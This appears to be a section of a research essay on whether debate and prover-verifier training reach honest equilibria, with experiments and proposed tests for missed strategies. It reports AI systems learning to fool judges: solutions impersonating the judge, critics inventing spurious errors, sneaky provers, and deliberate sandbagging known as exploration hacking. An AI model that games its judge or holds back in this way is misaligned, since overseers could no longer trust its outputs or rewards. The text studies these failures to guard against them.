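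This rearrangement is legitimate because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network's output doesn't change. Transformers have further symmetries of this kind, including some in their attention heads. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these symmetries to align independently trained models, then measured the loss along the straight line between them. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two models:

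| Pythia model | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

Most of the apparent barrier therefore came from different arrangements of similar solutions. The remaining barrier of 0.23 in the largest model in the table is small but not negligible, since at the barrier the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability on average. The barrier was also low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, but much higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size.

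These results give the optimistic view some support, because they make it less likely that each run falls into its own unrelated valley. But the barrier between two runs could also be low if both had failed to learn the same digits of a product.

SGD may not move from one solution to another even when the two are connected. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) moved a small recurrent network through weight space to different solutions of the same task, then trained it for another 8,000 steps. The loss fell, but the weights stayed near their new positions and did not tend to return to the original solution. The solution a run reaches can therefore depend on where it starts, even when the solutions differ little in loss.

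Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes to the weights of finished models. Benchmark scores hardly changed until the weights had moved a certain distance, then collapsed. This stable region, or basin, was wider in larger models. Scores stay nearly flat within the basin partly because a benchmark counts each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers instead, the results changed smoothly.

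They also searched for the most damaging direction and found that even a short move along it destroyed the model's abilities. A wide basin shows that a solution withstands most random changes, but a better solution may still exist. Random changes are also a poor way to find one. In a model with seven billion weights, a random step typically moves only about 1/84,000 of its length along any one chosen direction, so it would almost certainly miss a narrow path to a lower loss.

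## Do games designed for honest play reach it in practice?

Researchers have trained neural networks in several games whose best play should be honest. Outside toy problems, nobody has shown that the players reached the intended equilibrium. In some runs the players barely changed, in some they improved for a while and then levelled off, and in others they learned to fool the judge.

### A prover that hardly changed

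Guan and Hou ran the experiment closest to the safety case of Buhl and colleagues, training language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the prover broke that claim down step by step. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, which judged the last claim by majority vote over several checks.

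The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of a Llama model with one billion weights. In each of up to 100 iterations, Guan and Hou ran three debates on every claim in a batch, then updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's verdicts. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from its starting policy. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator more often, but it allows only about 20 rounds of prover updates.

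The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting policy (a measure of how differently two policies behave) barely changed. When Guan and Hou trained models with 3 and 8 billion weights, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-weight model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they should have supported. The estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5 at every level, although its prompt included the passage.

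Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, and that a game can have honest equilibria which gradient-based training doesn't learn. They don't regard this as a refutation of the protocol, but even the structural claim goes beyond their evidence. A prover that has hardly changed could be at a local equilibrium, or there could be many useful small changes that training didn't find in 20 noisy updates. The drift penalty may also have kept the prover from changing. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract that agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator or to uninformative equilibria.

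The estimator's failure to improve is more informative, and it suggests a weak model or unreliable labels more than anything about games. In the theorem, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, but Guan and Hou trained theirs only to match the oracle's verdicts, which is ordinary supervised learning. The prover also barely changed, so the estimator's task was nearly fixed.

Guan and Hou partly concede this. The limitations they list include small models, limited computing, shallow debates and a lack of supervision over how the prover splits claims. They also describe the rewards as noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness. With such rewards, even a perfect optimiser might not learn honesty. Their planned future work would help separate these causes. They would first check the oracle on claims with known answers, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities improve,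 and only then bring back a learning prover.

### Which player should commit first

Prover-verifier games are simpler than debate. A prover tries to persuade a verifier to answer "yes", whatever the truth, and the verifier earns reward for answering correctly. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, worked out how the equilibria depend on the order of play:

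| Who commits to a strategy first | When the players see the problem | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier commits | The verifier checks proofs reliably |
| Both at once | After both commit | The verifier may check proofs reliably, or may ignore the prover |
| Prover | After both commit | The prover gives away no information |
| Any order | Before the verifier commits | The verifier fixes on the right answer to that one problem and learns no method |

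A leading prover hides information because doing so lowers its loss. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half the problems, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover reveals nothing, the verifier's best estimate is 50%, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the prover reveals the truth, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 99% when that answer is right and 1% when it is wrong, and the prover's average loss rises to 2.31. Prover-estimator debate also has a leading prover, but this result doesn't apply to it because its rewards guarantee an honest prover some payoff against any estimator.

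When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies simultaneously, they can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send good ones, and if the messages are worthless, the verifier is right to ignore them, so neither player can improve the outcome alone. This equilibrium resembles the dishonest pair of debaters that the safety case has to rule out.

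Anil and colleagues proved that training can avoid this trap in a toy problem. The prover sees a single bit and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send a genuine proof of 1 only when the bit is 1, but it can always send one of several meaningless tokens. If both players learn simultaneously by gradient descent, they converge to the right protocol, in which the verifier trusts only the genuine proof. If the prover leads, it ends up sending only meaningless tokens. Both theorems require every message to have some probability at the start, so they exclude cases where training never tries some strategies.

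In a slightly harder task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in an image of 10 by 10 squares. It could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and tried to fool it, both by training the prover further against it and by searching directly for misleading messages. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the direct search. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero on both tests.

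This is strong evidence that training found a sound protocol, though the task was tiny. Anil and colleagues warned that false but convincing proofs might still exist and be hard to find. They also cautioned against deploying such systems before making sure they have reached an equilibrium.

### Prover-verifier games with language models

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the prover-verifier game to grade-school maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. They made the verifier the leader. They had no guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium, so they aimed for what they call an "approximate local equilibrium".

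Each round trained a verifier on solutions from all earlier provers, then trained a prover against it. The prover alternated between a helpful role, which rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, which rewarded incorrect solutions that convinced it. Both models restarted from their initial weights each round, so only the growing collection of solutions carried over.

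The sneaky prover needed more training steps each round to fool the verifier. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. But a verifier that takes longer to fool is not necessarily sound. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of Kirchner and colleagues' three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round four. With a verifier ten times larger, every attack failed after the initial round, but each ran for only 8,000 steps, and a longer one might have worked.

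The outcome depended heavily on the verifier's size. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier of equal size did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the small verifier was too weak to check anything and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

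The choice of reward also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem requires a reward that always ranks success in the assigned role above failure. But a reward that essentially met this condition trained worse than one that broke it, since under the first reward the number of steps needed to fool the verifier no longer rose consistently. They hypothesise that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any maths. If so, a reward can have the right equilibria and still work poorly in training.

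Training in the game also reduced accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this loss by splitting the prover's job between a solver and a translator. The solver first learns to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. They proved that at every equilibrium of this new game, the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier accepts all correct solutions and no others.

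With Llama 2 models of 7 billion weights, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, well below what the model could achieve, since all of them started from the same base model. This does not show that the prover was stuck at a local minimum. Kim and Lee point out that it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap. They ran only two rounds and did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily.

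### A better strategy that training missed

Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. They proved that the approximate Stackelberg equilibria of the game, with the verifier as leader, are exactly the valid proof systems. They then compared this game with others on a puzzle in which the verifier must decide whether two networks of about ten points have the same structure. A simple way to do this is for the verifier to pick a random point in one network and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other.

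With a single prover to question, the verifier became nearly perfect. It did not improve when two provers debated each other, or when it could question two provers that shared the same goal. A good strategy must have existed in the game with shared goals, because the verifier could have ignored one prover and questioned the other. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the method is harder to learn with more than one prover. In theory, a verifier can settle a larger class of problems with two provers than with one, yet here training did worse with two. It is unclear from the results whether the two-prover runs had reached a bad local equilibrium, were on a plateau, or had failed because the verifier never tried the right question.

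In Hammond and Adam-Day's second experiment, verifiers based on GPT-4o-mini checked computer programs for subtle bugs, with help from provers based on GPT-4o. The two question-and-answer games raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. In the debate game, the verifier rejected too many correct programs, and training made this worse because it kept only the conversations in which the verifier had guessed right. If half the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 30% of the correct ones and 5% of the faulty ones, only 24% of the kept conversations end in acceptance, so the verifier sees few examples of accepting a program. Replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer removed most of the problem.

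That failure looked like a bad equilibrium but had a simple fix, much like the failures of exploration in reinforcement learning. Hammond and Adam-Day also acknowledge that they did not train with the more advanced methods they describe for finding Stackelberg equilibria. The modest gains are therefore weak evidence about what those methods could achieve.

### Debaters that learn to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate against itself, again on QuALITY questions. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the passage that the debaters quoted. Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by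 4 percentage points.

Better debating therefore led to better verdicts, but apparently not through the refutation of lies that Irving and colleagues had expected. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two advocates who never saw each other's arguments. It did just as well with single-turn debates, in which no one could refute anything. Arnesen and colleagues found that the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the passage, which probably helped more than refutation did. The model went through only two rounds of training and may have needed more to learn refutation. It also could not learn to choose the honest side, because the researchers assigned the sides.

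In a much larger experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard maths problems. The model played both Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, then decided whether Alice's answer was correct. If Alice earned a reward of r, Bob earned 1 − r.

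Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the players had stopped learning. Since a steady win rate can't show this, they matched each player against slightly older and newer versions of its opponent. Against a fixed Bob, newer versions of Alice did better for about the first 40% of training. Against a fixed Alice, newer versions of Bob did better for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently. If the players had been cycling, each new version should have kept gaining on the opponent's previous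 one, but Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of that.

This is good evidence that a debate between capable language models can stabilize. But each comparison spanned 5% of the training run, so the evidence covers only nearby policies. A very different critic might still have beaten Alice easily.

Kenton and colleagues do not know why accuracy levelled off below 77.3%. They did find that Bob had unused ability, since it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained it on true answers. Progress was slow when Bob instead had to convince the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was noisy. A poor signal from the judge would limit what Bob learned even if the loss had no bad minima.

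Kenton and colleagues started training with Alice prompted to give wrong answers, and accuracy still reached about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test. The model could still solve the problems, so Alice only had to learn to ignore an instruction. In a version with a weaker judge, they also prompted Bob to mislead. Alice recovered again, but Bob kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge still accepted them.

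### Good training in a flawed game

Bob's inventions earned reward, so they were not a failure to reach equilibrium. Bob's habit of criticising correct solutions also earned reward, and it persisted even under a prompt to confirm them. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them, as they did with limits of up to 150 words. If the judge has such a weakness, the best play is to exploit it, so training closer to equilibrium would make the players exploit it more.

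*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) calls debate a promising way to train models but lists judge exploitation as an open challenge. It proposes using a panel of judges, since a mistake that all judges share is harder to find than one judge's quirk.

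Researchers can separate flaws in the game from flaws in training by removing gradient descent from the experiment. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this with best-of-n selection, which means sampling several responses and keeping the one that scores best. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model judged each solution paired with each of its critiques. The group then calculated how accurate the chosen solutions would be as each side selected from more samples. Selecting from a set of samples can't get stuck at a local minimum, so if wrong answers still win, the fault must lie in the game, the judge or the samples.

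On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting the strongest critiques did not clearly improve on using ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that in full training, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because full training puts far more pressure on a fixed critic than choosing among a few samples does, and gives the solver time to learn what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that training the critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to get past an untrained one.

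Best-of-n selection can also miss rare outputs, because it selects only from what the model already produces. A kind of critique that occurs once in a thousand samples has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50. Reinforcement learning could gradually make such a critique common, and best-of-n selection would usually not reveal it beforehand.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

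In Go, the rules decide who has won, so there is no judge to fool. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The adversaries win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, although they do not play Go well. Human experts can learn the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also works against other superhuman Go programs without retraining.

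A Go program at equilibrium that plays each colour half the time would lose at most 50% of its games on average, whoever its opponent was. It would win half its games against a copy of itself, and no other opponent could do better against it than the copy does. KataGo's loss rate is about 47 percentage points above this limit.

KataGo is the clearest known case of very strong play that is far from equilibrium. Its other results did not reveal the weakness, because self-play games come out even whether or not play is near equilibrium, and wins over people and weaker programs are evidence only about those opponents. Debaters trained by self-play could have a similar weakness, and their win rates would not reveal it.

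Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the weakness by changing the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small patches. The researchers used a similar method to train a new program with a vision transformer instead, and it won two of three games against professional players.

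The original adversary beat the new program in 2.5% of games when the program had 512 search steps per move. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78% of games, even when the program had 65,536 search steps per move. The new program also misjudged the ring-shaped groups of stones that the attack relies on, even on a small 11-by-11 board. The weakness therefore does not come from convolutional networks. The researchers suspect either training through self-play guided by search or deep learning more generally.

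A blind spot in a game-playing program may or may not be the result of a bad local minimum. If neither copy of the program uses the attack that exploits it, the blind spot loses no games in self-play. Part of the attack may also bring no advantage, so small changes would not lead either copy to the full attack. The program would then be at a local equilibrium far from a global one. Another possibility is a failure of exploration, in which self-play produces the dangerous positions too rarely for training to correct how the program evaluates them. A third is that the network cannot easily represent the correct evaluation of every such position.

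Training against the attack failed, which is evidence that the weakness wasn't simply due to the attack being missing from training. Insufficient exploration could still be the cause, because a new adversary can look for variations that the training left out. To distinguish this from a local minimum, researchers would need to know whether small changes to the weights could remove the weakness, and win rates don't measure that.

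## What measurements could tell a local equilibrium from a global one?

A win rate compares a player only with the opponents it happens to meet. Exploitability compares it with the strongest opponent possible, and is the standard measure of how far two players are from equilibrium. Suppose A and B play a zero-sum game in which J(A, B) is A's average payoff. A tries to make J large and B tries to make it small. The duality gap is

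gap(A, B) = max J(A′, B) − min J(A, B′)

Here A′ ranges over every policy that could replace A, and B′ over every policy that could replace B. The gap is the most A could gain by switching policies plus the most B could gain by switching, so it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is half the gap, which is what a perfect attacker would earn on average if it played each role half the time.

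Two rock-paper-scissors players who always choose rock will draw every game, so their win rates look balanced. But either could gain one point per game by switching to paper, so the gap is 2 and the exploitability is 1, the highest possible. If both choose at random, the gap is zero.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) presents software that calculates exploitability exactly for five fairly large games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. A player can face between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in these games, yet the calculation takes under two minutes. Over 7,000 training runs, ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO did at least as well as methods designed to find equilibria. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which would probably use similar methods,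 though four of the five games resemble one another.

No one can do this calculation for debate. A single reply of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions.

The duality gap is also the wrong measure for a game with a leader and a follower. In the earlier game where B copies A's number, the gap is 4.30 at the better point and 5.36 at the worse one, so it is large at both. Two other quantities separate them:

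follower's shortfall = J(A, B) − min J(A, B′)

leader's shortfall = max over A′ of [min J(A′, B′)] − min J(A, B′)

The leader's shortfall compares payoffs after the follower has replied to each alternative. The follower's shortfall is zero at both points, while the leader's is zero at the better point and 0.60 at the worse one. Measuring the leader's shortfall in debate would require training a new estimator for every prover the company wanted to consider.

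### Why a failed attack proves little

All these formulas require a best response. In a large game, researchers look for one by freezing a player and training an attacker against it, usually with the same kind of reinforcement learning that produced the player. The attacker can also get stuck in a local optimum. Any gain it finds is real, so a successful attack proves that the players are not at a Nash equilibrium. A failed attack might mean that no better response exists, or only that this attacker didn't find one.

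Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much such attacks miss by aiming them at simple policies with known weaknesses. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, their trained attacker recovered 98.9% of the possible gain against a policy that played at random, but only 69% against one that always called. A search method designed for poker recovered 64.6% against the random policy and 99.1% against the one that always called. Using both attackers and keeping the larger gain would have recovered about 99% against each policy.

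The result in chess was more worrying. The attacker beat an early version of a chess program but failed against every version from later in training. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. But the program couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5, so the attacker very probably missed stronger ways to play against the program.

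Testing a policy against a near-equilibrium opponent can greatly understate how much it would lose to an opponent that targets its weaknesses. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues trained a policy that was slightly more exploitable than random play. A player very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a best response would have won from it, because equilibrium play protects a player from losing but isn't designed to exploit the other side's mistakes.

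A company could make a failed attack more informative by planting weaknesses in copies of its debaters and checking that the attack finds them. This would only show how well the attack finds weaknesses like the planted ones. Starting the attacker from a copy of the debater would also help with the problem in chess, since the attacker would win some debates from the start. But it might have the same blind spots as the debater.

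### Reading accuracy off the prover's payoff

Prover-estimator debate offers a test that doesn't require a best response for the prover. The soundness theorem limits what any prover can earn against a good enough estimator. If the estimator falls short of its best response by at most α, the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives

payoff ≤ accuracy / ρ^(d+1) + η + α

where accuracy is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Rearranging this gives a lower bound:

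accuracy ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (payoff − η − α)

If ρ = 2 and d = 2, then ρ^(d+1) is 8 and an honest prover with stable arguments can earn at least 0.125. Suppose the measured payoff is 0.12 and η is 0.005. If α is 0.005, the prover answers at least 88% of questions correctly. If α is 0.05, this lower bound falls to 52%.

This test is useful because it doesn't require the prover to be at any kind of equilibrium. If the prover's payoff is high and the estimator is good, the prover is accurate, even if its weights are at a local minimum and a better policy exists. The test also works without the stability assumption.

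α is hard to find. Setting an upper limit on it requires knowing how well the best estimator would do, which a trained attacker can't show. The theorem also measures α against a very capable estimator. With two subclaims per claim and the settings above, the bound on that estimator's size is about 20 million operations per bit of the question, ignoring constants, and any of these operations may consult the prover. A network that can't match such an estimator could have a large α even when trained as well as possible.

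An unusually high payoff is a sign that the prover is earning reward from the estimator's mistakes. A payoff of 0.2 in this example would confirm it, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and α must therefore be at least 0.2 − 0.125 − 0.005 = 0.07.

A low payoff shows that something failed but not why. At a payoff of 0.03 and an α of 0.005, the prover is guaranteed to be right only 16% of the time, though it might be right much more often. It might be dishonest, honest but without stable arguments, or unable to answer its own subclaims. Training might also have stopped at a local minimum or on a plateau. Guan and Hou faced a similar ambiguity when their prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, although their rewards differed from those in the theorem.

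Measuring payoffs also takes many debates. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the average to within 0.005 at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 debates. With three more levels of depth, the honest payoff shrinks from 0.125 to about 0.016, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 2.5 million debates. In general, each extra level multiplies the number of debates needed by ρ². If most debates had payoffs near zero and a few had large ones, the factor would be closer to ρ.

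Faulty records can distort these averages. Guan and Hou ran a control in which neither player learned, and the estimator's scores still varied widely. Some debates appeared to have perfect scores only because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

### Retraining against a frozen opponent

Buhl and colleagues propose training the estimator further while holding the prover fixed. If the prover's payoff falls, the original estimator wasn't playing a best response, and the size of the fall is a lower bound on α. For example, if the payoff drops from 0.12 to 0.09, α was at least 0.03, and the payoff test can never guarantee more than 68% accuracy for this prover.

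If the payoff doesn't fall, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking. This seems too generous, because a prover can be stuck at a poor local equilibrium that no estimator can exploit further. A was stuck this way at 0.96 in the earlier game, where B was already playing perfectly. Retraining the estimator only tests whether the follower can do better, so the leader may still have missed a better strategy.

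The reverse experiment retrains the prover against a frozen estimator, which can reveal strategies that the prover missed. But a gain may vanish once the estimator adapts, so the company should let the estimator learn before comparing payoffs. A lack of gain isn't conclusive either, because the frozen estimator may undervalue careful honest arguments.

Anil and colleagues ran this kind of test on their frozen verifier. Kenton and colleagues ran a much weaker form of it, using matches between neighbouring versions of each player.

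### Repeating the run

If several runs with different random seeds reach different payoffs, the poorer ones missed something that training can reach. If they all end in the same place, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose a better outcome occurs in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still consistent with the data at 95% confidence:

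| Runs that all end in the same place | Largest possible share of better runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if ten runs all reach the same outcome, a better one that a quarter of runs would reach could therefore still exist. No number of runs can rule out a better outcome that training never reaches, as in the case of the transformers that kept failing at multiplication.

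The formula also assumes the runs are independent. A company would probably repeat only the reinforcement learning and start every run from the same pretrained model, so a blind spot from pretraining could appear in all of them.

Results from only a few seeds can easily mislead. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on maths problems, using ten seeds for each of several reward settings. In one setting that gave heavy weight to rewards for intermediate progress, accuracy in three runs fell by 14 to 34 percentage points from its peak. Three seeds picked at random from those ten would have had a 29% chance of showing none of these falls. Because the three runs had done better earlier, the cause looks more like instability than a local minimum.

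Rudolph and colleagues found a clearer case of missed equilibria, because they could calculate exploitability exactly. In one version of Hex, a method that repeatedly trains best responses found a Nash equilibrium with some seeds but not others, using the same settings.

With repeated debate runs, a company could also test the estimator from one run against the prover from another, without extra training. If the borrowed prover received a higher reward than the estimator's own prover did, the original pair would not be at a Nash equilibrium. As with other attacks, failing to find a better prover would not show that the pair was at an equilibrium. A borrowed prover's gain might also disappear once the estimator adapted.

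### Starting from a better policy

A warm start tests a finished run against a policy that researchers know to be better. They put that policy into the game, let the opponent adapt to it, and continue training. If the payoff stays higher than in the original run, the original run did not reach a better policy that the network could represent and training could have kept.

If the payoff falls back to its old level, the better policy may not be stable in this game. The reward may favour another policy, or the training steps may be too large or noisy to stay near the better one. The result would not show that the original run had reached the global equilibrium, because a different starting policy might have remained stable.

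Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained models to hold back, then found that fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly restored abilities that reinforcement learning had failed to recover. Nobody has such examples for debate on questions beyond human ability. A company could teach a debater with true answers to questions that people can check, then move it into the debate game, but success on those questions might not carry over to the ones people can't check.

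### Sampling more answers

Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-reward attempt out of several, estimates how much more reward a model could get from strategies it already uses occasionally. If the best attempt earns much more than an ordinary one, a well-trained debater should be able to capture some of that difference. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling from a trusted model, because a model that deliberately avoids a strategy would leave it out of the samples too.

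Arcadia Alignment calculates this from a fixed pool of N answers, without sampling again for every n. Give the weakest answer rank 1 and the strongest rank N. The chance that best-of-n selects the answer of rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50, the strongest answer has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. In the calculation for a debate, the critic first selects the critiques that hurt each solution most, and the solver then selects the solution that does best against them.

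With n = 10, selection raised accuracy by 20 to 40% in some of Arcadia Alignment's settings. The test can therefore detect large amounts of missed reward, at least in models without debate training.

The gain is a lower bound on missed reward only if the scores are accurate, because picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high by chance as well as good answers. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of ten equally good answers will appear about 0.15 better than average. Scoring the chosen answer again and using only the new score removes this bias.

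The network must also be able to produce the selected answers without sampling several and choosing among them. Best-of-n chooses separately for each question, whereas training has to find one set of weights that works for all of them. A policy that samples ten answers and keeps the best can always achieve the measured gain, but it takes ten times as much compute to run, and a network of the same size that answers only once may not match it.

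If best-of-n finds no gain, any better strategies the model has are probably ones it rarely uses. The test is also far too imprecise to verify the tolerances in the debate theorem. Stronger selection makes the estimates noisier because they rely on fewer of the sampled critiques. This noise is partly why Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic.

### Predicting the value of more exploration

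Buhl and colleagues also propose training a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. If it predicted large gains, the company would have a reason to keep exploring, which would test the prediction. The company could trust a prediction of no gains only as far as the model had been accurate on similar runs.

Two papers describe related predictors, though neither applies one to debate. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model predicts the final gain from a proposed training experiment, given a full description of the experiment and any earlier results. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026), a small statistical model estimates whether another attempt at a proof will succeed. It uses the number of earlier attempts and signs of whether the prover is making progress or repeating the same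 kind of failure.

The theorem-proving predictor can learn from attempts that eventually succeeded. A predictor for debate could also learn from strategies that some run had discovered, but it would have no examples of strategies that every run had missed. A company could test it on early checkpoints to see whether it would have predicted later gains. Even if it passed, the company would still know little about whether it could predict gains from a kind of argument absent from all the records.

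### Checking the curvature

Curvature can show whether a run has reached a local minimum. In the tilted two-valley example, the second derivative of the loss is 12w² − 4, which is about −4 at the top of the hump, 7 in the worse valley and 9 in the better one. Where it is negative, the loss falls away from the point, so training can continue downhill. The positive values identify both valleys as minima but don't show which one is deeper.

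A network with a trillion weights has 10²⁴ second derivatives, far too many to calculate. Researchers can instead measure how the gradient g changes along a chosen direction v:

curvature along v ≈ v · [g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)] / 2ε

Here v has length 1 and ε is small. Each measurement takes two gradient calculations, and standard methods can use the same gradient differences to search for the direction in which the loss curves downward most.

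This check can miss plateaus. In the earlier example of six multiplied weights, the most negative curvature at a starting value of 0.01 is only about −0.00000005. Sampling noise would hide curvature this small, even though the run is far from a minimum. In reinforcement learning, an argument that never appears in the sampled debates has no effect on the measured curvature.

Games need a further correction, because the leader's curvature should include the follower's reply. In the earlier game with payoff −x² + 5xy − y², the leader's curvature at the origin is −2 if y stays fixed, so the leader wrongly appears able to improve. Including the follower's reply changes the curvature to +10.5. For debaters, this correction requires knowing how the estimator's best weights would change with each small change to the prover, which is much harder to calculate than ordinary curvature.

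### What the tests would cost

This is a rough ranking for a frontier model, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Test | Extra computing | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff test | Little for shallow debates, since training already records payoffs | An upper limit on the estimator's shortfall |
| Predicted returns | A few model calls per prediction | Records of many finished runs |
| Curvature check | Perhaps hundreds of gradient calculations | Batches large enough to suppress noise |
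| Best-of-n | Tens of thousands of model calls per question | A trusted model and accurate scores |
| Frozen opponent | Up to a full training run per attack | Several different kinds of attacker |
| Warm start | Up to a full training run | A policy known to be better |
| Repeated runs | One full training run per seed | Starting points that don't share a blind spot |

The order could change with the depth of the debate, but deeper debates cost much more to sample. With 20 rebuttals to every critique, Arcadia Alignment's sampling cost about $500 per question for the debaters and $3 for the judge, or about half a million dollars for a thousand questions. Adding another round with 20 replies to each rebuttal would raise the cost to roughly $10,000 per question.

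Full training runs are more expensive still. Arcadia Alignment's judging costs imply a price of about $6 per GPU-hour. Khatri and colleagues' largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, so at that price ten runs of the same size would cost about $6 million, and the 59 needed to bring the limit down to 5% would cost about $35 million. A frontier company's runs may be much larger.

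## Can learning theory detect or exclude a bad local equilibrium?

Through its Alignment Project, a programme of work on open alignment problems, UK AISI asks outside researchers, "Can learning theory detect whether models are at a local minimum?" It also asks for a critical learning rate for debate, a step size that would guarantee convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. UK AISI knows of no earlier work on the learning-rate question.

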